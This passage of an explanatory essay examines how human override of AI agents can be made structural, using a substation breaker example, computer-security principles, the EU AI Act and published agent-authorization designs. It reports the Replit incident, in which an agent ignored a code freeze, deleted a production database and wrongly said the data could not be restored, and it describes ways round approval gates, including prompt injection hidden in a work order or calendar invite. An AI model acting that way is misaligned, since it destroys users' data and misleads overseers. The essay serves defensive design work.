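# Whether human override of AI systems can be built into their architecture, and what it takes to disable it

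## What it means for a human override to be structural

A human override is a person's power to refuse, stop, reverse or replace an action of an automated system. Trains, aircraft and factory machines have had overrides for generations. AI agents have renewed the debate about them. These are programs that pursue a goal by sending commands, often many in a row, to other software and to equipment. Few people dispute that humans should keep some authority over what agents do. People disagree about whether a supplier should deliver the override as a setting that someone may later switch off, or build it into the system so that removing it means rebuilding or replacing something.

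For example, a regional electricity network company might give an AI agent in its control room access to the switching system. The agent reads measurements from substations and can send commands, including one to open the circuit breaker, a heavy switch that can interrupt current even during a fault, on the line that feeds a hospital. Opening it is sometimes right, such as when a storm has dropped a live wire across a road and anyone who touches the wire could die. But the hospital then depends on its backup generators, which sometimes fail to start. Opening this breaker is therefore a consequential action, meaning one that the system's designers or owners have classed as needing human authority because its harm would be serious or hard to undo.

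### Four powers over one breaker

The dispatcher, the person at the control desk, could have any of four powers over the agent, and having one does not mean having the others.

The dispatcher might approve the action beforehand, at a point called an approval gate. The agent displays the switching it proposes, and the breaker stays closed until the dispatcher authorises the command.

A breaker of this kind opens in a fraction of a second, so nobody can stop it midway. A dispatcher can interrupt a longer plan, in which the agent shifts load to a neighbouring line, opens the hospital breaker and then earths the dead line for a repair crew. However, halting between two of those steps can leave the network in a worse state than either the beginning or the end of the plan.

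Reversing the action means closing the breaker again, which restores power but does not help a patient whose ventilator failed in the meantime. It may also kill someone if the wire is still on the road or a crew has started work on it.

Shutting the agent down leaves the breaker in its current position. A kill switch is a means of halting an AI system, or its access to computers and networks, in an emergency. It prevents further mistakes by the agent but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the company also needs enough people on shift who can still run the network by hand.

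For an action this fast, prior approval is the only one of the four powers that reliably takes effect before the harm. It is also the only one that delays the action every time, including on the night when the wire is on the road.

### Who waits for whom

Engineers usually describe these arrangements by the person's position. A human *in the loop* must authorise an action before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches the system act and may intervene. If the dispatcher is away when the system decides to open a breaker, a propose-and-wait default keeps the breaker closed until the dispatcher returns, while an act-unless-stopped default lets the system open it.

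A finer scale comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work alongside machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out ten levels, which look like this for the hospital breaker:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the dispatcher works out what to do and does it |
| 2 | Lists all the switching options |
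| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Opens the breaker if the dispatcher approves |
| 6 | Gives the dispatcher a limited time to veto, then opens the breaker |
| 7 | Opens the breaker and always informs the dispatcher afterwards |
| 8 | Opens the breaker and informs the dispatcher on request |
| 9 | Opens the breaker and informs the dispatcher only if its own rules call for it |
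| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the dispatcher |

A system at level 5 proposes an action and waits for approval, while one at level 6 acts unless a person stops it. A single system can be at several levels at once, because the model distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The agent might collect and interpret substation readings with no human involvement and still be at level 5 for operating the breaker. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a dispatcher who approves switching plans is doing a different job from one who draws them up.

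Designers of AI agents have produced their own versions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the user's role. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action. At the fifth the user is an "observer", who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An observer in the control room could therefore shut the agent down but would have none of the other three powers.

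In that scheme the user may set the conditions under which an approver-level agent must ask, which seems to be ordinary practice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation to a person when the agent encounters a warning sign such as an irreversible operation. The review treats the level of autonomy as "a configurable parameter of the harness", the program that connects the model to its tools. A company can adjust that level for each task and each tool.

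*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent whose human approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its configured level indicates. Even an accurate configuration describes only the agent's current level, and none of these scales records how easily someone could move the agent from level 5 to level 6.

### Three ideas from computer security

Computer scientists faced a similar problem around 1970, when many people began sharing one machine and some of them could not be trusted with everything on it. Three ideas from that period also apply to the breaker.

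One way to make a human override structural is to deny by default. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), advised designers to list what each user may do and refuse everything else, because mistakes in such a list are easier to notice. Suppose a company lists the commands that its AI agent may send without approval. If an engineer leaves a harmless command off the list, the agent gets stuck, someone complains and the engineer fixes it. If the company lists the forbidden commands instead and the engineer forgets the one that opens a hospital's breaker, nobody notices the mistake until the breaker opens.

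The principle needs care outside a computer. Refusing access to a file is nearly always safe, but refusing to open a breaker can be dangerous if it leaves a wire live. Power networks partly reduce this danger with protective relays, simpler devices that open a breaker on certain electrical faults with no human or AI involved. An approval gate on the agent is easier to justify where relays handle the fastest emergencies, but they do not detect every fallen wire.

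Another idea is to check every access, not only in normal operation but also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the control room, a gate on the main console achieves little if the agent can reach the same breaker through a maintenance connection or the backup control centre. A dispatcher's approval to open the breaker on Tuesday should not still work on Thursday, when a different patient is in surgery.

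The remaining idea is to keep the checking part small and hard to tamper with. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted to hold secret and unclassified information on one computer. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that it met the first two requirements.

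Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a file, and the hardware check was off while most of the operating system ran. If the operating system is counted as the checker during that time, then the checker had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively. Anderson concluded from such cases that any program that is not subject to the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test.

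This rule is hard to apply to AI agents. If the agent's own software decides whether an action is serious enough to send to the dispatcher, then the agent is part of the approval gate, and no one can test a large language model completely. The solution is to put the decision in a separate enforcement point, a component that every command must pass through and that can block it. For the breaker, this could be a simple device that lets it open only with a valid approval.

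Anderson saw "little chance" that a finished general-purpose operating system, on which users could run any program, could be "made secure by retrofit". In the same study, Anderson accepted that a narrow service, such as a database that accepts only queries, could be made reasonably safe on an existing machine if users had no other way in and the people who built and maintained the software were trustworthy. An agent that can reach the breaker only through a short list of switching commands looks more like the database than the operating system.

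### Configurable and structural overrides

Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user. A reference monitor in front of the breaker would likewise hold back a faulty or misbehaving agent. It offers much less protection against the operator (the person or organisation that runs the system day to day, not the supplier who built it), because the operator has the passwords and the keys to the building.

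Two control rooms could have the same agent and the same screens, both at level 5, but differ in how hard it is to remove the requirement for human approval. In the first, the requirement is a line in a configuration file, which a shift manager with the administrator's password can change from their desk in under a minute. In the second, a small controller at the substation rejects any opening command that lacks the dispatcher's cryptographic signature. The controller runs only a signed build, meaning software that carries the supplier's own signature, so the hardware can refuse altered versions. To remove the approval requirement, the second company must either persuade the supplier to write and sign new software or send a technician to replace the controller.

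The first company has a *configurable override*, which someone can switch off by changing a setting in the running system. The second has a *structural override*, which someone can remove only by rebuilding, re-signing or physically altering part of the system. Dispatchers could not tell the two rooms apart on an ordinary day. *Supervisory Primacy*, a paper on human authority over AI, makes nearly the same distinction, between a configuration flag and a rebuild from source.

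The second company can still get around the override because it owns the substation. It can buy a controller from another supplier or run a wire around the existing one, and no signature scheme can prevent either. No override is impossible for its owner to remove, so "structural" has to be a matter of degree. The natural way to measure it is by the people, time, keys and physical access needed to disable the override, and by the traces that disabling it leaves.

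Saltzer and Schroeder discussed most of the ingredients of this measure. One was the *work factor*, the effort needed to get past a protection compared with the resources of whoever is trying. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords are a real obstacle to someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can get through them all in less than half a second. The effort needed to disable an override likewise depends on who is trying. Reprogramming a controller may be hopeless for a dispatcher but routine for the company's engineering department. Saltzer and Schroeder also cautioned that work factors are often impossible to calculate, because people tend to defeat protections indirectly, through errors in the implementation. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required by the easiest way around the override, which its designers may not have thought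 of.

To show how a break-in can leave traces, they gave the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in easily but will wreck the cabinet, so the owner will know. They thought this worked less well inside computers, where a clever intruder can erase the record of the intrusion. By the same reasoning, a log on the operator's own server is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the override. A request in the supplier's files or a broken seal at the substation is harder to make disappear.

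How hard an override is to disable also depends on who holds the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held separately, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. They also showed why it is difficult to determine what a given person can do. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The same checks are needed in the second control room. If the supplier has handed over its signing key, the network company can rebuild the software itself, perhaps in an afternoon, and much of the difference between the two rooms disappears. A setting that takes two people from two organisations to change, with a notice to a regulator each time, might well outlast a "structural" override whose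 owner has a good software team and an automatic build process.

The distinction is still meaningful. A storm lasts a night or two, so an approval requirement that takes a week and an outside company to remove will outlast the storm, even if the shift manager wants it gone. The same delay applies when the manager is right and the controller is wrongly blocking a necessary command, so being hard to disable is not good in itself. The difficulty of disabling an override should also be kept separate from the difficulty of using it, since a stop button should be hard to disconnect but easy to press.

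### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to deliver "high-risk" AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them decide not to use a system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

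Article 14 recognisably includes three of the four powers over the breaker: stopping, reversing and, through the decision not to use the system, shutting it down. It does not generally require approval beforehand. The closest it comes is a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and even this rule has exceptions for policing and border control. An agent that opens the hospital breaker first and informs the dispatcher afterwards could therefore satisfy Article 14. The article seems to be written more for systems that give advice than for systems that act, since a person can disregard a recommendation to open a breaker, but disregarding the system has no effect once it has opened the breaker itself.

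Article 14 also doesn't specify how hard the override must be to remove. The provider may build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer (roughly, the operator) to implement, or do both. Under that wording, the configuration file and the signed controller are equally acceptable. A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading, because the article requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system for as long as it is in use, ties the measures to the level of risk, and aims to reduce dangers under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A shift manager switching off approvals in a storm is surely foreseeable. But this argument rests on what the words imply, and it doesn't establish how many people or keys removal should require. Technical standards, which are late, could set that number.

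That lateness is one reason the duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved that date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026.

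It is uncertain whether the breaker agent counts as high-risk. For electricity supply, Annex III covers AI that serves as a "safety component", a term the Omnibus narrowed. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is solely for efficiency, convenience or automation. An agent sold to isolate dangerous faults seems to qualify, but the same software sold to speed up routine switching might not, even though it can open the same breaker.

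Other countries have not obviously gone further. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared policy in seven countries and the EU. They observed that agents can change external systems before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policy instruments often do not directly address who has authority over an agent and who may intervene.

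The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private network company that installs its agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without being subject to Article 14. Rebuilding the controller to remove a structural override might well count as a significant design change and bring the agent under the Act, whereas disabling an override by changing one line in a configuration file probably would not.

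## The case for building human authority into the command path

European law lets suppliers put the override in either the configuration file or the signed controller. The argument for the controller starts with the night of the storm, when a shift manager has the most reason to switch approvals off and a wrong command could do the most harm. If the override is only a setting, the hospital's protection depends on a tired manager leaving it on.

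Jorge Enrique Flores Montano, the founder of JM Automated Solutions, gave the plainest statement of this view in *Supervisory Primacy* in May 2026. He objects to full autonomy because it can make accidents hard to investigate, not because AI systems decide badly. Investigators have to establish who or what made the decision, on what information and after what review. They may be unable to do so if the machine acted alone, or if human approval was a setting that someone could have turned off beforehand.

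The proposed design has three requirements. The system must propose any consequential action and wait for a human decision before taking it. It must write every command to a permanent log before sending it. The supplier must compile the rules that protect human authority into signed builds, so that removing a rule requires rebuilding the software from source.

### Why the system has to wait

Suppose the hospital's breaker takes 200 milliseconds to open, and the dispatcher needs five seconds to notice an alert, understand it and press stop. If the agent acts unless stopped, the breaker has been open for 4.8 seconds when the dispatcher presses stop. In those five seconds the agent could have opened 25 breakers one after another.

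Flores Montano calls this a race condition, the programmers' term for a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Training the dispatcher to react faster won't help, since nobody can read an alert in a fifth of a second. It helps somewhat if the agent announces each action and waits ten seconds before taking it. A dispatcher at the desk can then stop the action in time, but one who is on the phone to a repair crew for half a minute can't. However long the delay, some interruption will last longer. Propose-and-wait removes the race because the breaker stays closed until an approval arrives, whether that takes five seconds or an hour.

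The dispatcher's five seconds also delay the agent when it is right and the wire is on the road. Flores Montano treats this as the central tension of the design. At five seconds each, a dispatcher could approve at most 12 actions a minute and would have no time for anything else. If the system allows only an instant for each approval, the dispatcher will approve actions without considering them. The proposed solution is to require approval only for actions that come slowly enough for a person to consider, which gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which actions need approval.

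### One command from start to finish

Four mechanisms put the commitments into practice: a single logged channel for commands, automatic halts, a gate before execution, and a ban on one action triggering the next. Flores Montano describes them in general terms. For the hospital breaker they might work like this:

1. A sensor sends a reading that suggests a fallen wire. The system logs the reading and compares it with a short list of conditions for an automatic halt. A halt can stop the agent faster than any person could, and the dispatcher may only learn of it afterwards. Tonight none of the conditions applies.
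2. The agent works out that the breaker should open and submits the command to the command bus, the one channel that all commands must use.
3. The gate examines the command. It can allow it, hold it with an explanation in plain language, or recommend something safer, such as moving the hospital to a neighbouring line first. Opening this breaker is on the list of consequential actions, so the gate holds the command.
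4. The dispatcher reads the proposal and the agent's reasons, and approves.
5. The system writes the approval and the command to the log, and only then sends the command. The breaker opens 200 milliseconds later.
6. The substation reports that the breaker is open. The agent's plan is to earth the line next, but the report doesn't set that off. Earthing is consequential too, so the agent has to propose it and the dispatcher has to approve again.

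The automatic halts look like an exception to the principle because no one approves them first. Flores Montano accepts them because the system logs every halt and a person can undo it with a resume command. This is reasonable where stopping is safe, but it may not be safe between steps 5 and 6, when the line is dead but not yet earthed. A halt also can't open a breaker, so if a wire is on the road, the public still depends on the protective relays and the dispatcher.

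The order of events in step 5 matters if the computer crashes. A system that sends the command before logging it could leave an open breaker and no record of who opened it. Logging first avoids this, though the log then shows only that the system was about to send an approved command. Flores Montano says that replaying the log "reconstructs exact state". That may be true of the software, but replaying the log can't establish the position of a breaker ten miles away. After a restart the system should check the breaker's position, and it should certainly not resend an old command to a line where people may now be working.

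A log that can only grow does not sufficiently protect against an insider with administrator access, so Flores Montano adds further requirements for high-consequence uses. Each record must carry a signature and a link to the previous one, which exposes silent changes. Different staff must run the service that writes the log and the service that keeps it. A copy must go almost immediately to write-once storage under separate control.

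The weakest part is the list of eight rules for the signed build, because not all of them are easy to imagine as code. One calls for review by an institutional ethics board. Software can only partly enforce another, "override always available", because it also forbids employers to punish staff for using the override. Although signed software can refuse an unapproved command, it can't stop a manager from disciplining a dispatcher whose override appears in the log.

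Flores Montano discloses that he invented MILO, the patent-pending product that illustrates the design. The paper reports no measurements or results from a working control room, so its case rests on its reasoning. It leaves for future work how quickly people use the override under stress and whether the log survives a hostile shutdown, and it describes even the need to rebuild from source only as a target.

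### Where the gate sits

In this design the gate is on the command bus, which protects the hospital only if the agent has no other route to the breaker. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on controlling what agents may do and compared six positions for the enforcement point. For the breaker, the choice comes down to roughly these:

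| Where the rule is | What information is available there | How a command could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Everything the agent has read | The model fails to follow the instruction |
| The agent's own software | The task, the plan and the steps so far | The agent or a sub-agent uses a route that this software doesn't control |
| A separate policy service | The command, its target and the credentials attached | The agent finds a connection to the substation that avoids the service |
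| The substation controller | The command and its signature | The agent obtains a valid approval, or exploits a flaw in the controller |

A rule near the model can draw on more context but is easier to avoid. Near the equipment the reverse is true.

Surapani and colleagues argue that something independent of the model must be able to refuse the commands it proposes, and they do not count a prompt as an enforcement point. They acknowledge that training helps, because models that have learned to rank their operator's instructions above text in documents propose fewer unauthorised actions. But a small failure rate is still dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If a malicious instruction hidden in a work order succeeds 2% of the time, fifty independent attempts have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

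A gate at the substation can fail too if the agent can approve its own proposals. *Human Authority*, a page from a wiki on AI in nuclear operations, sensibly requires that the confirmation come through a separate channel and that the AI have no means of producing it. The agent therefore can't have access to the dispatcher's signing key, or to the dispatcher's computer while the key is plugged in.

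*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets out the other conditions that such a guarantee must meet to count as built in. Every path to the equipment must have a correct enforcement point, the keys must be intact, and the command that runs must be identical to the one verified. The last condition is easy to overlook. If the dispatcher's signature covers the word "open" but not the breaker number, an approval for breaker 14 will also open breaker 41.

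### The Replit deletion

A rule that existed only in the prompt failed publicly in July 2025. SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent builds software from a user's descriptions. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. By SaaStr's account, its instructions to the agent included eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, then deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

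The agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* noted that the app was a demonstration, although the deleted data was real. The lasting damage was therefore modest.

The agent could delete the live records because it already had access to them. Previewing, testing and the live app all used one database, so an agent with permission to experiment also had permission to destroy the live records, and nothing else prevented it from doing so. The eleven warnings were only text for the model to process, and SaaStr wrote that enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

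In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company had begun over the weekend to separate development databases from production ones automatically. Masad also announced better recovery tools and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

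According to *Development and production*, part of Replit's current documentation, the company's agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any change to the database's structure that could remove data, and makes the changes only after the user approves. Users can still turn on manual editing and alter live data themselves.

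This is good evidence that a barrier helps, but it is one incident, and nobody has published a count of deletions before and after the change. It gives less support to another of Flores Montano's claims, that a system designed to act unless stopped can't become one that waits for approval unless its foundations are rebuilt. Replit did have to change its architecture, but it started rolling out the main change within days. Restricting one dangerous permission can evidently be much easier than redesigning the whole system.

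The barrier also has limits. The agent still writes the app's code, and the published app can write to the production database, so a faulty deletion routine could presumably reach the live data once a user publishes it. A check on the database's structure wouldn't necessarily catch the routine. The freeze may also still be mostly a request to the agent, as SaaStr doubted that planning-only mode would enforce one.

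### Whose authority a command carries

Replit's barrier doesn't need to check the reason for a deletion, because the agent is never allowed to make one in production. Other actions are harder to control because whether they should be allowed depends on whether the user or an outsider asked for them.

Surapani and colleagues approach this with what they call a principal hierarchy. The human user whose request starts the task is at the top, followed by the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it calls on, and the tools that carry out the work. Authority should only shrink on the way down. If a dispatcher asks for a summary of tonight's faults, the agent has permission to read fault reports, and no sub-agent should end up with permission to operate switches. The tools are also a way in for attackers, because they return emails, web pages and work orders that may contain instructions.

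The review traces a hypothetical request through such a system. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants permission to read only that week's calendar. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside email address. The system has labelled the invitation text as untrusted. When the agent tries to look up the salary, the enforcement point refuses, because the personnel system is outside the permission and the request derives from untrusted text. It refuses the email on similar grounds and records its decision. No component has to recognise the sentence as an attack for these refusals to happen. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

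Surapani and colleagues then move the enforcement point around:

- A guard next to the model could block the email, but a sub-agent that called the email tool directly would bypass it.
- A wrapper around the email tool would detect the outside address. It would have no information about the invitation, so it couldn't distinguish this message from one that the user wanted.
- A gateway at the email service would receive a valid credential, and would have to refuse all outside email or let this one through.

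A guard must track the whole task to have enough information to refuse a command for the right reason. If a command bypasses the guard, only a check at the service itself catches it. The recommended design uses several layers together.

For the hospital breaker, the dispatcher can supply some of the missing context. The substation controller doesn't need to establish why the agent proposed opening the breaker if the dispatcher has already done so. But the dispatcher needs to know whether the proposal came from a sensor or from a sentence in a contractor's work order, and only software close to the agent can provide that information. A signature at the substation is much less useful if the control room screen shows only "Open breaker 14?"

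The review turns these ideas into seven requirements, which translate to the control room as follows:

| Requirement | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The company can trace each command to a particular dispatcher, not only to "the agent" |
| Explicit delegation | The approval names the breaker, the operation and the purpose |
| Narrowing | A sub-agent never has more permission than the agent that called it |
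| Limits on combining | The agent can't piece together more from several permitted sources than its task needs |
| Expiry | The approval lapses when the task ends or changes |
| Enforcement at the time of action | An independent component can refuse the command |
| Tamper-resistant records | Nobody can quietly alter the history, and it leads back to a person |

Surapani and colleagues used published documentation to rate two set-ups that companies can deploy today and a hypothetical one that spans two organisations. None met all seven requirements. Amazon's Bedrock Agents did fairly well on enforcement because every call passes through a permission check, but the check identifies the agent's role, not the person it is working for. None of the three limited what an agent could combine. The review also cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations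 could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment.

The seven requirements support the case for an independent gate, but they don't make that gate hard for the operator to remove. Surapani and colleagues worry mostly about attackers, careless users and agents that exceed their instructions. In their hierarchy, the operator sets the policy. A network company could satisfy all seven requirements and still keep its approval rule in a file that the shift manager can edit.

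### Models that only advise

In a stricter version of this view, the model cannot send commands at all. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a rule of "non-self-execution", under which a model's output can never directly trigger the use of force, coercion or any other strategically consequential action. The model produces analysis and options. State-controlled software checks them, people review them, and only authorised officials can turn them into decisions. Officers must also be able to reject an output without disrupting the work, and to trace which model, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or high-stakes cases go automatically to a more senior level.

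In the control room, the agent would write a switching plan and the dispatcher would operate the breaker. The agent would have no connection to the substation, so there would be no gate for it to bypass. This is probably the safest arrangement if the dispatcher has time to do the switching, but the company would lose much of the speed and labour-saving it wanted from an agent.

Wei and Shu worry more about a model's supplier than about a disobedient model. Their paper responds to the public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models. They want the state to own the constraints, the logs and the approval process, and to be able to replace one company's model with another's. The state could then remove the human approval, but the supplier could not. This is hard to reconcile with a signed build from a supplier,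 because whoever holds the signing key decides which rules stay. An override that is structural for one party can be a setting that another can change, so a buyer should ask whom it is supposed to restrain. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they withhold the inner workings of their design as trade secrets.

In medicine, waiting for approval may sometimes be impossible. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that every autonomous diagnostic system in sub-Saharan Africa should have a human override as a condition of purchase. Buyers would ask whether a patient or clinician can stop the system's output from taking clinical effect before a human has reviewed it. If neither can, the paper argues, buyers should not deploy the system, however accurate it is.

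Yet one of Brown and Yamoah's own examples is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places with no radiologist. Requiring a radiologist to approve every result would defeat its purpose. They ask for something weaker, a way for patients or clinicians to request a human review before anyone acts on the result. Someone still has to be available to do the review, and they leave to future research whether that is feasible in poorly staffed clinics. Their proposal shows that suppliers can be required to build in an override without a human having to approve every action.

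### Who decides what counts as consequential

All these designs depend on someone correctly identifying the actions that need a person. Flores Montano leaves this to each deployment and offers no standard list. Surapani and colleagues also call it a deployment decision but suggest candidates: messages to outsiders, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and the release of new software.

The most serious weakness in the case is that if a structural gate reads a configurable list, someone can disable the human override by editing the list. Suppose the network company has a signed gate that nobody on site can alter, but the list of breakers that require approval is an ordinary file. The shift manager can mark the hospital's breaker as routine in under a minute. The gate will still work as designed, but it will let the agent open the breaker without human approval.

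Flores Montano's guidance on drawing up the list doesn't settle how to classify actions that are both dangerous and urgent. Under that guidance, consequential actions, "by definition", should come at a pace that allows deliberate approval. But a fallen wire near a hospital may not allow time for that. If the company classes the response as consequential, someone may die during the wait for approval. If it classes the response as routine because there is no time to ask, it removes the human from one of the most dangerous decisions in the building.

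The supplier could compile the list into the signed build along with the gate, but the network changes. A dialysis clinic may open on a line that used to serve only warehouses, or the hospital may get a second supply. If every correction needs a new build from the supplier, which may be slow and expensive, the list will often be out of date. Office agents have this problem on a larger scale. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. They warn that an agent can gain new powers when an outside tool changes, even if the operator has installed nothing, and recommend fresh approval whenever that happens.

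A list of single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. If two lines feed the hospital, it seems sensible to treat opening either breaker as routine while the other line is live. One agent opens the first breaker for maintenance. A few seconds later another agent, working from an old reading, opens the second. Both actions pass the test, and the hospital loses power. The ban on automatic chaining wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it brings the human back only before the next *consequential* action. The company could have a language model judge each command in context, but that would put a model that nobody can test completely back inside the gate.

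A partial solution is to make approval requirements easy to add and hard to remove. The gate would treat every command as consequential unless it appeared on a short list of routine ones. Any dispatcher could take a command off that list immediately, but adding a command would require a signed build or the agreement of a second organisation. On the night of the storm, the shift manager could demand more approvals but not fewer.

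For the few breakers that matter most, the company could do without the list of routine commands. The controller at the hospital's substation would require a dispatcher's signature for every opening command from the agent, however the agent's software had classified it. This is practical for a few dozen breakers whose importance rarely changes. It is much harder for an office agent with a general tool for running commands, since the same tool can list the files on a disk or erase them. The operator has to classify each possible use of the tool and will be tempted to call most of them routine, because someone has to review every use that isn't.

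## The case for keeping human approval a setting

The supplier of an office agent can't classify those uses in advance, because it can't tell which of its customers' disks hold the only copy of something, though the customer usually can. The case for leaving approval adjustable starts with the idea that the people who run a system tend to know more than its builder about what could currently go wrong with it.

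Suppose the network company runs the same agent in a training simulator and on the live network. Requiring a dispatcher to approve every opening of a simulated breaker protects nobody. Risk on the live network also changes. While contractors rebuild the hospital's substation, the hospital draws its power from another one, so opening the old breaker doesn't affect patients. The agent should need approval again from the day they reconnect the line. If the approval rule is fixed in a signed build, it will be too strict during the work or, if the supplier relaxes it, too loose afterwards.

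Safeguards also go wrong. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic added a check to Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, that made it stop and ask before a command sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, according to Anthropic's change log, it narrowed the check so that other commands and scheduled runs no longer stopped at it. Anthropic made this repair in one of the software updates it releases every few days. A supplier that updates this often can fix a safeguard without making it optional, but a maker of substation controllers probably can't. If its controller starts rejecting valid approvals during a storm, the company needs someone on shift who can get round the safeguard, though anyone who can repair a safeguard quickly can usually disable it just as quickly.

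### Designs with adjustable authority

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for robots. The agent proposes an action, and a separate software layer allows it, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. That layer's rules depend on where the robot is. A simulation profile relaxes the limits on force and needs no human approval, while a profile for spaces shared with people restricts where the robot may move and requires approval for some actions. The operator changes the profile without changing the agent.

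The same layer has five authority modes, which would look like this in the control room:

| Authority mode | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirms an action before the agent takes it |
| Approval-on-escalation | Confirms only the high-risk actions |
| Interrupt-enabled | Can pause or stop the agent at any time |
| Takeover-enabled | Can take direct control of the switching |
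| Review-only | Inspects what the agent did afterwards |

The layer can also tighten control during a task. In one example, a person walks up to a robot that is fetching an object. The layer pauses the robot, hands the decision to a human supervisor and lets the robot continue once the area is clear. A gate that only checks commands before they run would miss this risk, since the command was harmless when the robot began.

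The rules in this design are adjustable, but the position of the gate is fixed, which makes the design better. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the layer, assuming the equipment accepts commands only from that layer. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Its rules presumably allowed the rest, since no action bypassed the layer. When conditions changed during a task, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. These results come from software in simulation, so they don't show whether a hurried operator would remember to take the robot out of review-only mode after a test.

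*AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, goes further in leaving the choice to the user. Where to use AI is normally an architectural decision, but the pattern postpones it until the system is running by adding a switch that turns the AI component on and off. An expert may also review the AI's decisions before they take effect, and a fallback can return the system to its earlier state. A built-in guard can keep the AI from starting outside the conditions it was designed for.

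CSIRO's examples mostly give control back to a person. Tesla drivers can turn off driver assistance, and the staff member on Baidu's self-driving minibus takes over by braking. It's hard to object to switches like these, although CSIRO warns that frequent switching may disrupt a system that has to respond in real time. It also warns that once the AI is off, performance depends on the non-AI components. For the network company, those would be its manual procedures and the staff who still remember them. The switches in coding agents are more controversial because they also let a user remove human approval.

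### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code can read and edit a programmer's files and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in what the agent can do without asking:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files in the working folder, and common file commands there |
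| Plan | Reading and exploring; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Anything that a second model, the classifier, doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; everything else fails |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

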